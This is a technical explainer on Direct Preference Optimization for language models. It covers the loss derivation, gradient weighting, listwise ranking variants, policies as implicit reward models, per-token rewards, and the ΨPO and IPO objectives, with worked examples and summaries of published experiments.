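A shift f(x) added to the reward of every answer to a prompt can't be detected from comparisons. This limitation makes DPO possible, because β log Z(x) is such a shift and cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared. The derivation would fail if a rater instead gave single answers a thumbs-up with probability σ(r(x,y)), because Z(x) would not cancel.

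The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy π that developers want to train, and to choose its weights by maximum likelihood. The result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )]

This is the reward-model loss with r(x,y) replaced by the implicit reward, r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the implicit reward can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. Training normally starts with π equal to π_ref, so every implicit reward starts at 0 and every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

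### The gradient and its weight

Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's weights gives

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) × (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down. An appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two answers in its derivation, which would reverse the direction of training. The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) is the same weight as in reward-model training, but computed from the implicit rewards, so the pairs those rewards rank in the wrong order again get the most weight.

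Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −121 and the rejected one −94, while the policy in training gives them −120 and −95. The log-ratios are +1 and −1. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, and their difference is 0.2. The loss is then −log σ(0.2) = 0.598, and the weight is σ(−0.2) = 0.450. If the log-ratios were −1 and +1 instead, the loss would be 0.798 and the weight 0.550. The policy still gives the rejected answer a much higher probability, perhaps because it is shorter, but the loss depends only on how far each probability has moved from the reference.

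The weight falls slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, it reaches 0.1 only when the two log-ratios differ by about 22, which means that the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of 3.5 billion. For two answers of 200 tokens, this requires raising the probability of each token in one answer by only about 6% and lowering it in the other by about 5%. At β = 0.5, a difference of 4.4 is enough. A larger β therefore limits the policy's movement by making each pair's weight fall sooner, and the DPO loss contains no separate penalty term.

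Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight. Their "unlikelihood" baseline raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with an optional coefficient on the second term. They included it in their film-review sentiment experiments but not in those on summarization and dialogue, where it produced mostly meaningless text. In the two sample summaries they print, the model repeats the word "when" dozens of times.

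The unlikelihood baseline is a fair test of the weight in DPO's gradient, even though it also lacks a reference model. The reference probabilities are constants, so they affect the gradient only through the weight. Removing the weight therefore removes the reference model too, leaving the unlikelihood update with a coefficient of 1. That update never stops pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. The baseline's failure shows that training needs some way to limit this push, but not that it must be DPO's weight.

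### The same substitution for rankings

Plackett-Luce probabilities also stay the same when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount, so β log Z(x) cancels at every stage of a ranking, as Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. The loss for a ranking y₍₁₎, …, y₍K₎ is

L_PL = −E[ Σₖ ( r̂(x,y₍ₖ₎) − log Σⱼ≥ₖ exp r̂(x,y₍ⱼ₎) ) ]

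The ranking loss is the same as the DPO loss when there are two answers. With three answers, it starts at log 6 = 1.79 because an untrained policy makes all six orders equally likely. The loss for the ranking A, B, C is 0.72 when the policy matches the scores of 2, 1 and 0.

The ranking loss and the pair loss affect middle answers differently. At the start of training on the ranking A, B, C, the first choice, A from all three, raises A's implicit reward with weight 2/3 and lowers the other two with weight 1/3 each. The second choice, B over C, raises B and lowers C with weight 1/2 each. The totals are +2/3 for A, +1/6 for B and −5/6 for C. If a developer splits the ranking into three pairs, the totals are +1, 0 and −1, because B's win over C cancels its loss to A.

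The advantage of a full ranking over pairs depends on which pairs are kept. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that many academic studies score several answers with a reward model and keep only the best and the worst, which discards all information about the answers in between. Keeping all the pairs preserves the full ranking. Training on the ranking and training on all its pairs then differ in statistical efficiency, as Haldar and colleagues explain.

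Splitting rankings into pairs loses a modest amount of efficiency. If the Plackett-Luce model is true and the answers are about equally good, the standard variance formulas imply that a developer who splits rankings of three answers needs about 4% more rankings to estimate the scores equally precisely. For rankings of nine, the figure is about 14%.

The ranking loss also needs a complete order, or at least an ordered top few. If raters only sort items into good and bad, the likelihood is a sum of the probabilities of every possible order of the good items. Ten good items have 3.6 million orders, and *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, calls the sum infeasible even for moderate numbers of items.

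### What listwise training has achieved

Rafailov and colleagues reported no experiments with the ranking loss. In their sentiment experiment, they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and formed six pairs from each set of four. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared different losses directly. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from a T5 model with 770 million parameters and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to compare the answers with one another. They then trained the smaller model with each loss and measured how often the reward model preferred its answers to those in the original dataset.

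For Reddit summaries, DPO on all the pairs won 88.5% of comparisons and the Plackett-Luce version won 88.3%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 91.1% and 90.6%. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, also found no clear difference. On 155 test prompts from OpenAssistant, a dataset with human-ranked answers, DPO won 25.5% and the Plackett-Luce version 23.5%, a gap of about three prompts.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a loss called LiPO-λ, which keeps the pairs but weights them unequally. A pair gets more weight when its answers differ more in quality, and when swapping them would change the top of the policy's current ranking. Plackett-Luce treats answers with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as answers labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. In LiPO-λ, the quality part of the weight is about fifty times larger for the top and bottom answers of the first list than for those of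 the second. LiPO-λ had win rates of 90.6% on summaries and 92.6% on dialogue. The reward model used to score these answers had also labelled the training data, but human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. They picked its summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for the ranking version. For dialogue the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%.

An earlier method, from Song, Yu and colleagues' *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023), looks more favourable to rankings. It also uses a series of choices, but it scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy, and adds a supervised loss on the best answer to keep the text fluent. They trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, and a separate reward model rated the results out of 100. Their method scored 55.4 and DPO 52.8 with only two answers per prompt, so longer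 rankings cannot explain that advantage. When they added a third answer written by the language model Alpaca, DPO was slightly ahead (59.3 against 58.7). With a third answer from ChatGPT, their method led by 68.0 to 64.1.

Most of the rise with ChatGPT's answers seems to come from the answers themselves. The score for ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer rose from 48.8 to 63.8 when these answers became available. Song and colleagues also tried keeping only the first choice in each ranking, which lowered the score by 0.6 points with Alpaca's answers and 0.2 with ChatGPT's.

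Tang and Feng repeated the comparison on a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used a reward model to rank five answers per prompt, then tested the results on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks, where GPT-4.1-mini compared the model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models.

| Loss | Feedback | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | The same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
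| DPO | One pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce | Best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows | One pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Here Plackett-Luce beats DPO, but on AlpacaEval the advantage disappears after adjusting for length, so it may come from longer answers. Splitting rankings into pairs does worse here than in the LiPO experiments. Under Plackett-Luce, knowing the second-best answer in addition to the best makes almost no difference.

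The Mallows model assumes that the better answer wins with a fixed probability for each prompt, however small the difference in quality. Tang and Feng derive a loss from it that replaces −log σ(d) with a multiple of σ(−d), where d is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss grows without limit as d becomes more negative, while σ(−d) levels off at 1, so a mislabelled pair does less harm. With a single pair per prompt, this loss beats DPO on AlpacaEval by 8.5 points, compared with 12.8 for the best method. Longer rankings add little. With the Mallows loss, the win rate was 51.2% for the best of five, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for a complete ranking, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

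Haldar and colleagues found that Plackett-Luce did slightly better than DPO after the same number of training steps. They measured the rank correlation between the target order of five answers and the order of the trained model's log-probabilities per token. On three models the correlation was 0.113, 0.047 and 0.453 with Plackett-Luce, compared with 0.100, 0.042 and 0.448 with DPO. They had kept only rankings in which neighbouring answers had clearly different scores, which favours a ranking loss. The version of their own loss based on total variation, another measure of the distance between distributions, reached 0.149, 0.129 and 0.486. Like the Mallows loss, this version replaces the logarithm with a function that levels off. Answers from Llama 3B trained with it beat those of the untrained model 95% of the time, compared with 69% for Plackett-Luce. On Llama 8B the figures were 55% and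 49%.

Much of the improvement in these studies thus seems to come from the shape of the loss or the quality of the answers, and less from modelling the whole ranking. Longer rankings also give raters more chances to make mistakes. Wu and colleagues guard against this by mixing the loss for the observed ranking with the loss for the worst possible one. The worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's own order, so they can find it by sorting the answers instead of searching every order. In their experiments, this largely preserved performance when the rankings were clean and helped when they were noisy. Most developers avoid the issue by using pairs. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the ranking version of DPO is "far less used in practice".

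### Running DPO

In the original recipe, the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and asks people which is better. Most developers now use existing datasets in which a strong language model has judged answers from other models. Lambert describes two views of how to build these datasets. Tülu 3's developers found that some of the answers should come from the model being trained. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead took preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than their source.

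Each answer then takes one forward pass through the policy and one through the frozen reference policy, and each pass gives a log-probability for the answer. A pair produces four numbers, such as the −120, −95, −121 and −94 above. Subtracting the reference log-probability from the policy log-probability gives each answer's log-ratio, and the loss is computed from the difference between the two log-ratios. Gradients flow only through the policy, and training involves no text generation.

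With 7 billion parameters each, the two networks take 126 gigabytes, half as much as the four networks of standard RLHF. The reference probabilities never change, so developers can also compute them in advance and remove the reference policy from memory. Lambert says this halves peak memory use, but the reference policy's frozen weights take up only 14 of the 126 gigabytes, so a developer who trains every parameter should expect to save less.

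Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and they say they barely tuned it. The LiPO experiments used 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues also defaulted to 64 pairs per update and a learning rate that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps. According to Lambert, other developers took some time after DPO's release to discover that it needs such low learning rates.

As in standard RLHF, the reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. If that model did not write the answers in the dataset, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the result as both the starting point and the reference. They did this with Anthropic's dialogues, which came from an unknown model. The derivation does not require this step, because it uses π_ref only as the policy from which the KL penalty measures distance. But the loss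 depends on the policy's probabilities only for answers in the dataset. If the reference policy would almost never write those answers, training on them provides little information about the ones it does write.

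## The policy as an implicit reward model

DPO's loss trains a policy and also fits a reward, because it uses each answer's log-ratio in place of a reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, prove that policies can express every reward function that matters for the RLHF objective. Empirical results on how well trained policies judge answers are mixed.

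### One reward from each class

Two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x) for some function f. A reward function and all those equivalent to it form an equivalence class.

Rafailov and colleagues' Lemma 1 states the familiar fact that all rewards in a class predict the same preferences, and Lemma 2 states that they also have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both every answer's weight, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and the normalizer Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so every probability stays the same. Comparisons can therefore determine the optimal policy even though they can only identify the reward's class.

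Theorem 1 assumes that β is positive and that π_ref gives every answer a probability above zero. Every class then contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. To prove it, take any reward r in the class and call its optimal policy π_r. From the derivation of DPO,

r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The left side differs from r only by a function of the prompt, so it belongs to the same class as r. The right side has the required form.

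Each class contains only one such reward. If two policies π and π′ had equivalent implicit rewards, then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Both policies sum to 1 over all answers, so the extra factor must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. DPO therefore picks the one reward in the class for which

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1

For this reward, Z(x) is already 1, so the weights form the optimal policy without division. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a uniform reference policy, the reward at β = 1 equals the log-ratios found earlier (0.691, −0.309 and −1.309). At β = 0.5, it is 0.478, −0.522 and −1.522. The gaps between answers are the same, but the zero point depends on β and π_ref.

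PPO has no such fixed zero point, which can make its updates noisy. The usual remedy is to shift the scores so that human-written answers get about 0. Rafailov and colleagues regard this shift as a rough estimate of β log Z(x) from a single sample.

Conversely, any language model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, even without DPO training. For example, a model fine-tuned on Shakespeare has an implicit reward that favours Shakespearean text over what its base model would write. Being "secretly a reward model" in this sense therefore does not mean that a model's reward reflects what people prefer.

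The theorem's most demanding condition is "for some policy π", because π can be any distribution over answers. A real network can represent only some of these distributions, and when it cannot represent the best policy, DPO and two-stage RLHF can produce different policies. The assumption about π_ref is milder, because language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability. The theorem also concerns only which rewards a policy can express. It does not guarantee that training on a limited set of comparisons will find the right reward, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how accurate the learned reward is on unfamiliar data.

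### Three numbers for the same answer

An answer's implicit reward is easy to confuse with its probability under the policy or with the score from a separately trained reward model. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference policy usually gets it wrong. After some DPO training with β = 0.1, the numbers might be as follows.

| | "Sydney" | "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under π_ref | 0.60 | 0.10 |
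| Probability under the trained policy | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Implicit reward | −0.029 | 0.110 |
| Score from a separate reward model | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The trained policy still writes "Sydney" more often, but its implicit reward is higher for "Canberra" because training has tripled that answer's probability and cut the probability of "Sydney" by a quarter. The separate reward model also scores "Canberra" higher, but by a much larger margin. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its scores predict that 86% of raters will choose "Canberra", while the implicit rewards predict 53%.

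More training would probably correct the policy here. But even at the optimum, the probability and the implicit reward can rank answers differently, as they did for answers A and B with the skewed reference policy.

### Ranking answers by probability

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured "ranking accuracy", the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They used the policy's raw probabilities rather than their ratio to the reference model's because users see answers sampled from the policy. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm's validation set, four chat models with 7 billion parameters, two of them trained with DPO, scored between 40% and 42%.

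Scores below 50% may come partly from length, because longer answers usually have lower probabilities and preferred answers are often longer. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the same four models scored 53% or 54%.

They also calculated how a perfectly trained policy would do. If a share p of raters prefer y_w, the optimal policy satisfies

π\*(y_w|x)/π\*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

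If people prefer one response to another with probability p, the reward gap under Bradley-Terry is log(p/(1 − p)). The formula for π\* therefore multiplies the reference policy's probability ratio for the two responses by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With β = 0.1 and p = 0.9, this factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which is enough to overcome most biases in the reference policy. Over a range of β, the median ideal accuracy for the four models was between 93% and 99% without the length adjustment. That ideal assumes perfect training on the same comparisons used for the test, so any model would fall somewhat short of it.

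Another of their theorems helps to explain why real training falls so far short. Let c = log(π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), which is positive when the reference policy favours the rejected answer. The DPO loss for the pair is

−log σ( β [log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) + c] )

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the first logarithm is at least zero, which happens exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). For "Sydney" and "Canberra", c is 1.79, and the loss only has to fall from 0.693 to 0.608. For the earlier pair with reference log-probabilities of −121 and −94, c is 27, and the loss has to fall to 0.065. By then the pair's weight in the gradient is about an eighth of what it was at the start. If both answers have 200 tokens, a c of 27 is an average bias of only 0.135 per token, so a small bias per token can add up to a total bias that is hard to reverse.

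In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained three models on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 training pairs. When Pythia-2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected the ranking of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the gap in implicit reward for pairs already ranked correctly.

This is good evidence that DPO rarely reverses the order of two given answers, but weaker evidence that it fails to learn the preferences. If training reduced the bias from 27 to 10, the preferred answer would become 24 million times more probable relative to the rejected one, but ranking accuracy would not change. Higher ranking accuracy also does not always mean better answers. Pythia's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, at first rose with ranking accuracy during training, then fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Chen and colleagues themselves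 advise against using ranking accuracy to measure a model's quality.

### The implicit reward as a judge

A more direct test is to train the same network on the same comparisons in two ways, once with DPO and once as an ordinary reward model, and see which version orders new pairs better. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained on one of three datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives the share of pairs ordered correctly, averaged over the three models.

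| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On data like the training data, neither the implicit nor the explicit reward model has an advantage, and the explicit one was more accurate in 52% of the runs. On the other datasets it was more accurate in over 90% of the runs, by about 3 points on average and 7 at most. It also did better when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the answers, by using a newer model to write them. The exceptions include Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, whose implicit reward model was slightly more accurate on UltraFeedback pairs (67.0% against 66.2%) and clearly more accurate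 on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models (73.6% against 62.0%).

A few points of accuracy can matter when a judge labels new training data. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, had it write eight answers to each new prompt, and trained it again on the best and worst answers. After two rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when the pairs were chosen using an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% when they were chosen using the policy's own implicit reward.

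### Why wording matters more to a policy

These differences are puzzling, because the two kinds of judge can share their data, loss and starting network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones. This rules out the proposed explanation that a policy has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers, while a reward model only has to recognise them. A policy can give every correct answer an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ and β both at 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, so a policy that initially wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write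 a correct answer fewer than three times in a trillion.

They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of connected points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. On new networks, Pythia-1B trained with DPO never wrote a correct route itself, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit version at 98.0%.

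Razin and colleagues trace the gap instead to how explicit and implicit reward models treat individual tokens. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". An explicit reward model represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, which its last layer turns into a score. If the lists for "Yes" and "Sure" are similar, training that raises the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure".

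A policy's last layer instead gives every possible next token its own raw score, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If training changes only this layer, the DPO update raises the raw score of "Yes", lowers that of "No" and doesn't change those of "Sure" and "Nope". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and with one-token answers, the implicit reward ranks any pair of answers that are both missing from the training data no better than chance. An explicit reward model can still order them correctly if its lists of numbers separate good answers from bad ones.

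With longer answers, the implicit reward can be much less accurate than chance, because raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues wrote four replies expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, then trained four small models to prefer agreement, each once as an explicit reward model and once as an implicit one. All of them ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

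They then used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
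| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results for changed wording fit the explanation, especially in mathematics. The implicit reward's ten-point lead when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code does not fit it, and Razin and colleagues say that other factors probably contribute. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning tests, where Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% as an explicit reward model and 71.7% as an implicit one. The two studies also differ on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where the explicit model led by less than 2 points in one and more than 10 in the other. Lin and colleagues tuned the training settings for each kind of model on that dataset, which may explain some of the difference. The sensitivity to wording therefore seems well supported,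 but it is still unclear which kind of model generalizes better to a new subject.

### Rewards for single tokens

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) repeats the derivation with each token as a separate action. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. Each token contributes β log(π(token|s)/π_ref(token|s)), where s is the prompt and the text so far.

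Let V(s) be the expected future reward from s onwards, minus the KL penalty, if the optimal policy writes the rest. If a token turns s into s′, then

β log(π\*(token|s)/π_ref(token|s)) = r(s,token) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's log-ratio measures its advantage, the reinforcement learning term for the reward the token earns immediately plus the change in the reward expected from the rest of the answer. The Q-function gives the expected total reward after choosing a particular token and continuing optimally. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that a language model's raw token scores always form the Q-function for some reward.

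When we add up the log-ratios over an answer, every intermediate value of V cancels, leaving the answer's total reward minus V at the prompt. V at the prompt is β log Z(x), so the result agrees with the original derivation.

Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number between 20 and 30. The first digit can be 2 or 3, and the second can be 3 or 4. The reference policy picks each option with probability 0.5, and β is 1. Only 23 is correct, and it earns a reward of 2 once both digits are written.

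| Answer | Reward | First digit's log-ratio | Second digit's log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| 33 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 34 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

The three wrong answers have the same implicit reward, but the log-ratios show which digit is wrong: the second in 24, and the first in 33 and 34. Once the first digit is wrong, the second makes no difference.

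The table would look the same if the reward were given token by token, with 1 point for starting with 2, another for following it with 3, and −1 for following it with 4. Per-token rewards are equivalent in this wider sense if they differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the text. Such rewards lead to the same optimal policy and, since Φ cancels over a whole answer, to the same preferences.

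In principle, DPO can learn which tokens were at fault from judgements of whole answers. In the example, this requires the right implicit reward for all four answers. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a trained policy's token rewards depend on how well it generalises. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues examined this in a Pythia-2.8B model trained on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The wrong tokens got noticeably lower rewards, and the rewards for the other tokens changed little. They present this as an early sign from individual examples and do not measure how often it works.

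### Using the implicit reward to write

Ordinary decoding follows the policy's probabilities, so it keeps any bias left over from the reference policy. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) instead chooses tokens by their log-ratios. At each step, the method keeps only the tokens whose probability under the DPO policy is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's, then picks the one with the highest ratio of DPO probability to reference probability. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" were single tokens with the probabilities given earlier, picking the most probable token would produce "Sydney". Alignment-aware decoding would produce "Canberra", whose ratio is 3 compared with 0.75 for "Sydney", as long as the required fraction was no more than two thirds.

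Berdoz and colleagues report that without the filter, the method typically produces degenerate text. A token whose probability rose from one in a million to ten in a million would have a ratio of 10 and could beat every sensible continuation. Common words that hold a sentence together would score too low, because both models already give them high probabilities and their ratios stay close to 1.

They tested the method on six preference datasets with four Llama and Qwen models. Its answers beat those the same DPO policy produced by always taking the most probable token in 60% to 99% of comparisons. The method runs both networks for every token, so they also compared it with picking the better of two answers, and it won 59% to 95% of the time. Where preference data were scarce, they used the method to write new training answers, which also improved the policy's ordinary decoding.

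## ΨPO and IPO: what should be maximised

RLHF and DPO both maximise a policy's average Bradley-Terry score minus a KL penalty. But a developer might prefer to maximise another measure of people's preferences, such as how often an answer wins. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put both goals into one formula, called ΨPO. They argue that maximising the score lets a policy drift far from the reference policy when the data contain one-sided preferences, and they propose an alternative called IPO.

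"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF makes two approximations. It replaces preferences between two answers with a score for each answer, and it relies on a reward model trained on collected answers to score the new ones that the policy writes. DPO removes the second approximation because it has no separate reward model, but it still depends on the first.

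### One objective for both methods

Take a single prompt, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Let μ be the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. ΨPO maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where y comes from the policy π, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. This is the RLHF objective with a different reward, g(y), which is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over opponents y′ from μ. The best policy therefore has the familiar form, with π\*(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

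To recover RLHF, set Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. If Bradley-Terry holds, the log-odds of y over y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so

g(y) = r(y) − E[r(y′)]

The last term is the same for every y, so RLHF, DPO and this version of ΨPO have the same optimum. For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a uniform μ, g is 1, 0 and −1. When Bradley-Terry fails, DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum, but it may no longer maximise average log-odds.

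Log-odds give a lot of weight to small increases in win probabilities that are already close to 1. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.996 adds about as much to the objective as raising one from 0.50 to 0.73. Azar and colleagues doubt that this is desirable.

### How β stops mattering

Suppose y beats y′ every time. As with the answer that won all ten of its comparisons, the best-fitting score gap r(y) − r(y′) is then infinite. The best policy satisfies

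π\*(y′)/π\*(y) = [π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y)] × exp(−gap/β)

As the gap grows, the right side goes to zero for any finite β, so in the limit the policy never generates y′, however strong the KL penalty is meant to be.

Few preferences are unanimous across a population, but small samples often are. If 80% of people prefer y, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and five raters 33% of the time. With a single rater, the usual case in preference data, the record is always unanimous, and 20% of the time it favours the answer that fewer people prefer. DPO can then lower its loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability to zero, even though 20% of people prefer that answer, or 80% if the rater was in the minority.

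The argument also assumes that the policy can fit each pair separately and that training continues until the loss stops falling. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, defend the first assumption by arguing that policies have billions of parameters and most pairs have only one or a few labels. They prove that if every answer appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, all minima of the DPO loss have an infinite gap for each pair. In this setting, β affects how fast the gap grows but not its limit.

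The second assumption is less realistic. Developers usually stop after a few passes over the data, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the problem. For this reason, Im and Li analyse a finite number of training steps in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* instead of assuming convergence.

### Why a poorly fitted reward model can help

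Ordinary reward models are trained with the same logistic loss as DPO, but their scores stay finite in practice. Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, caused partly by regularisation, and argue that it keeps the KL penalty effective.

For example, suppose reward-model training stops when the winner's score is 3 points above the loser's, and the reference policy gives both answers the same probability. The RLHF policy then picks the winner 95% of the time at β = 1 and 73% at β = 3. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

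This explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues support it with observations about common practice, not an experiment. A DPO run that stops early also has finite gaps. The advantage they describe comes from how developers train reward models, and the RLHF objective does not guarantee it.

### Maximising the win rate instead

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q, so the reward g(y) is p(y ≻ μ), the average probability that y beats an answer drawn from μ. Because this probability lies between 0 and 1, the ratio between two answers' probabilities can change by a factor of at most exp(1/β) from its value under the reference policy. This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

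Win rates exist even when preferences form a cycle, so IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model. But an answer's win rate depends on its opponents, the answers it is compared with. If A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, A's win rate is 0.204 higher than B's when the opponents are equally divided among the three answers, and 0.150 higher when nearly all of them are C. The log-odds gap between A and B is 1 in both cases. When the Bradley-Terry model is true, IPO therefore gives up a measure that does not depend on the opponents. An online version of IPO compares answers from the policy being trained, so the opponents change as the policy changes. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, this version is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method of Nash learning from human feedback.

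*IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents an unrelated method with the same abbreviation, Implicit Preference Optimization. In that method, a language model rates its own answers by the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is suitable. The highest- and lowest-rated answers form a preference pair for ordinary DPO.

### Deriving the squared loss

Developers could train a reward model to predict win rates and then run reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues avoid both steps with a derivation that starts like DPO's. Let h(y,y′) be the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y′:

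h(y,y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))

Multiplying h by β gives the difference in implicit reward. For the best policy, the partition function cancels and

h(y,y′) = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/β

There is one such equation for every pair of answers, and the best policy solves them all. Azar and colleagues turn these root-finding problems into a single loss by squaring the errors:

E[(h(y,y′) − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/β)²]

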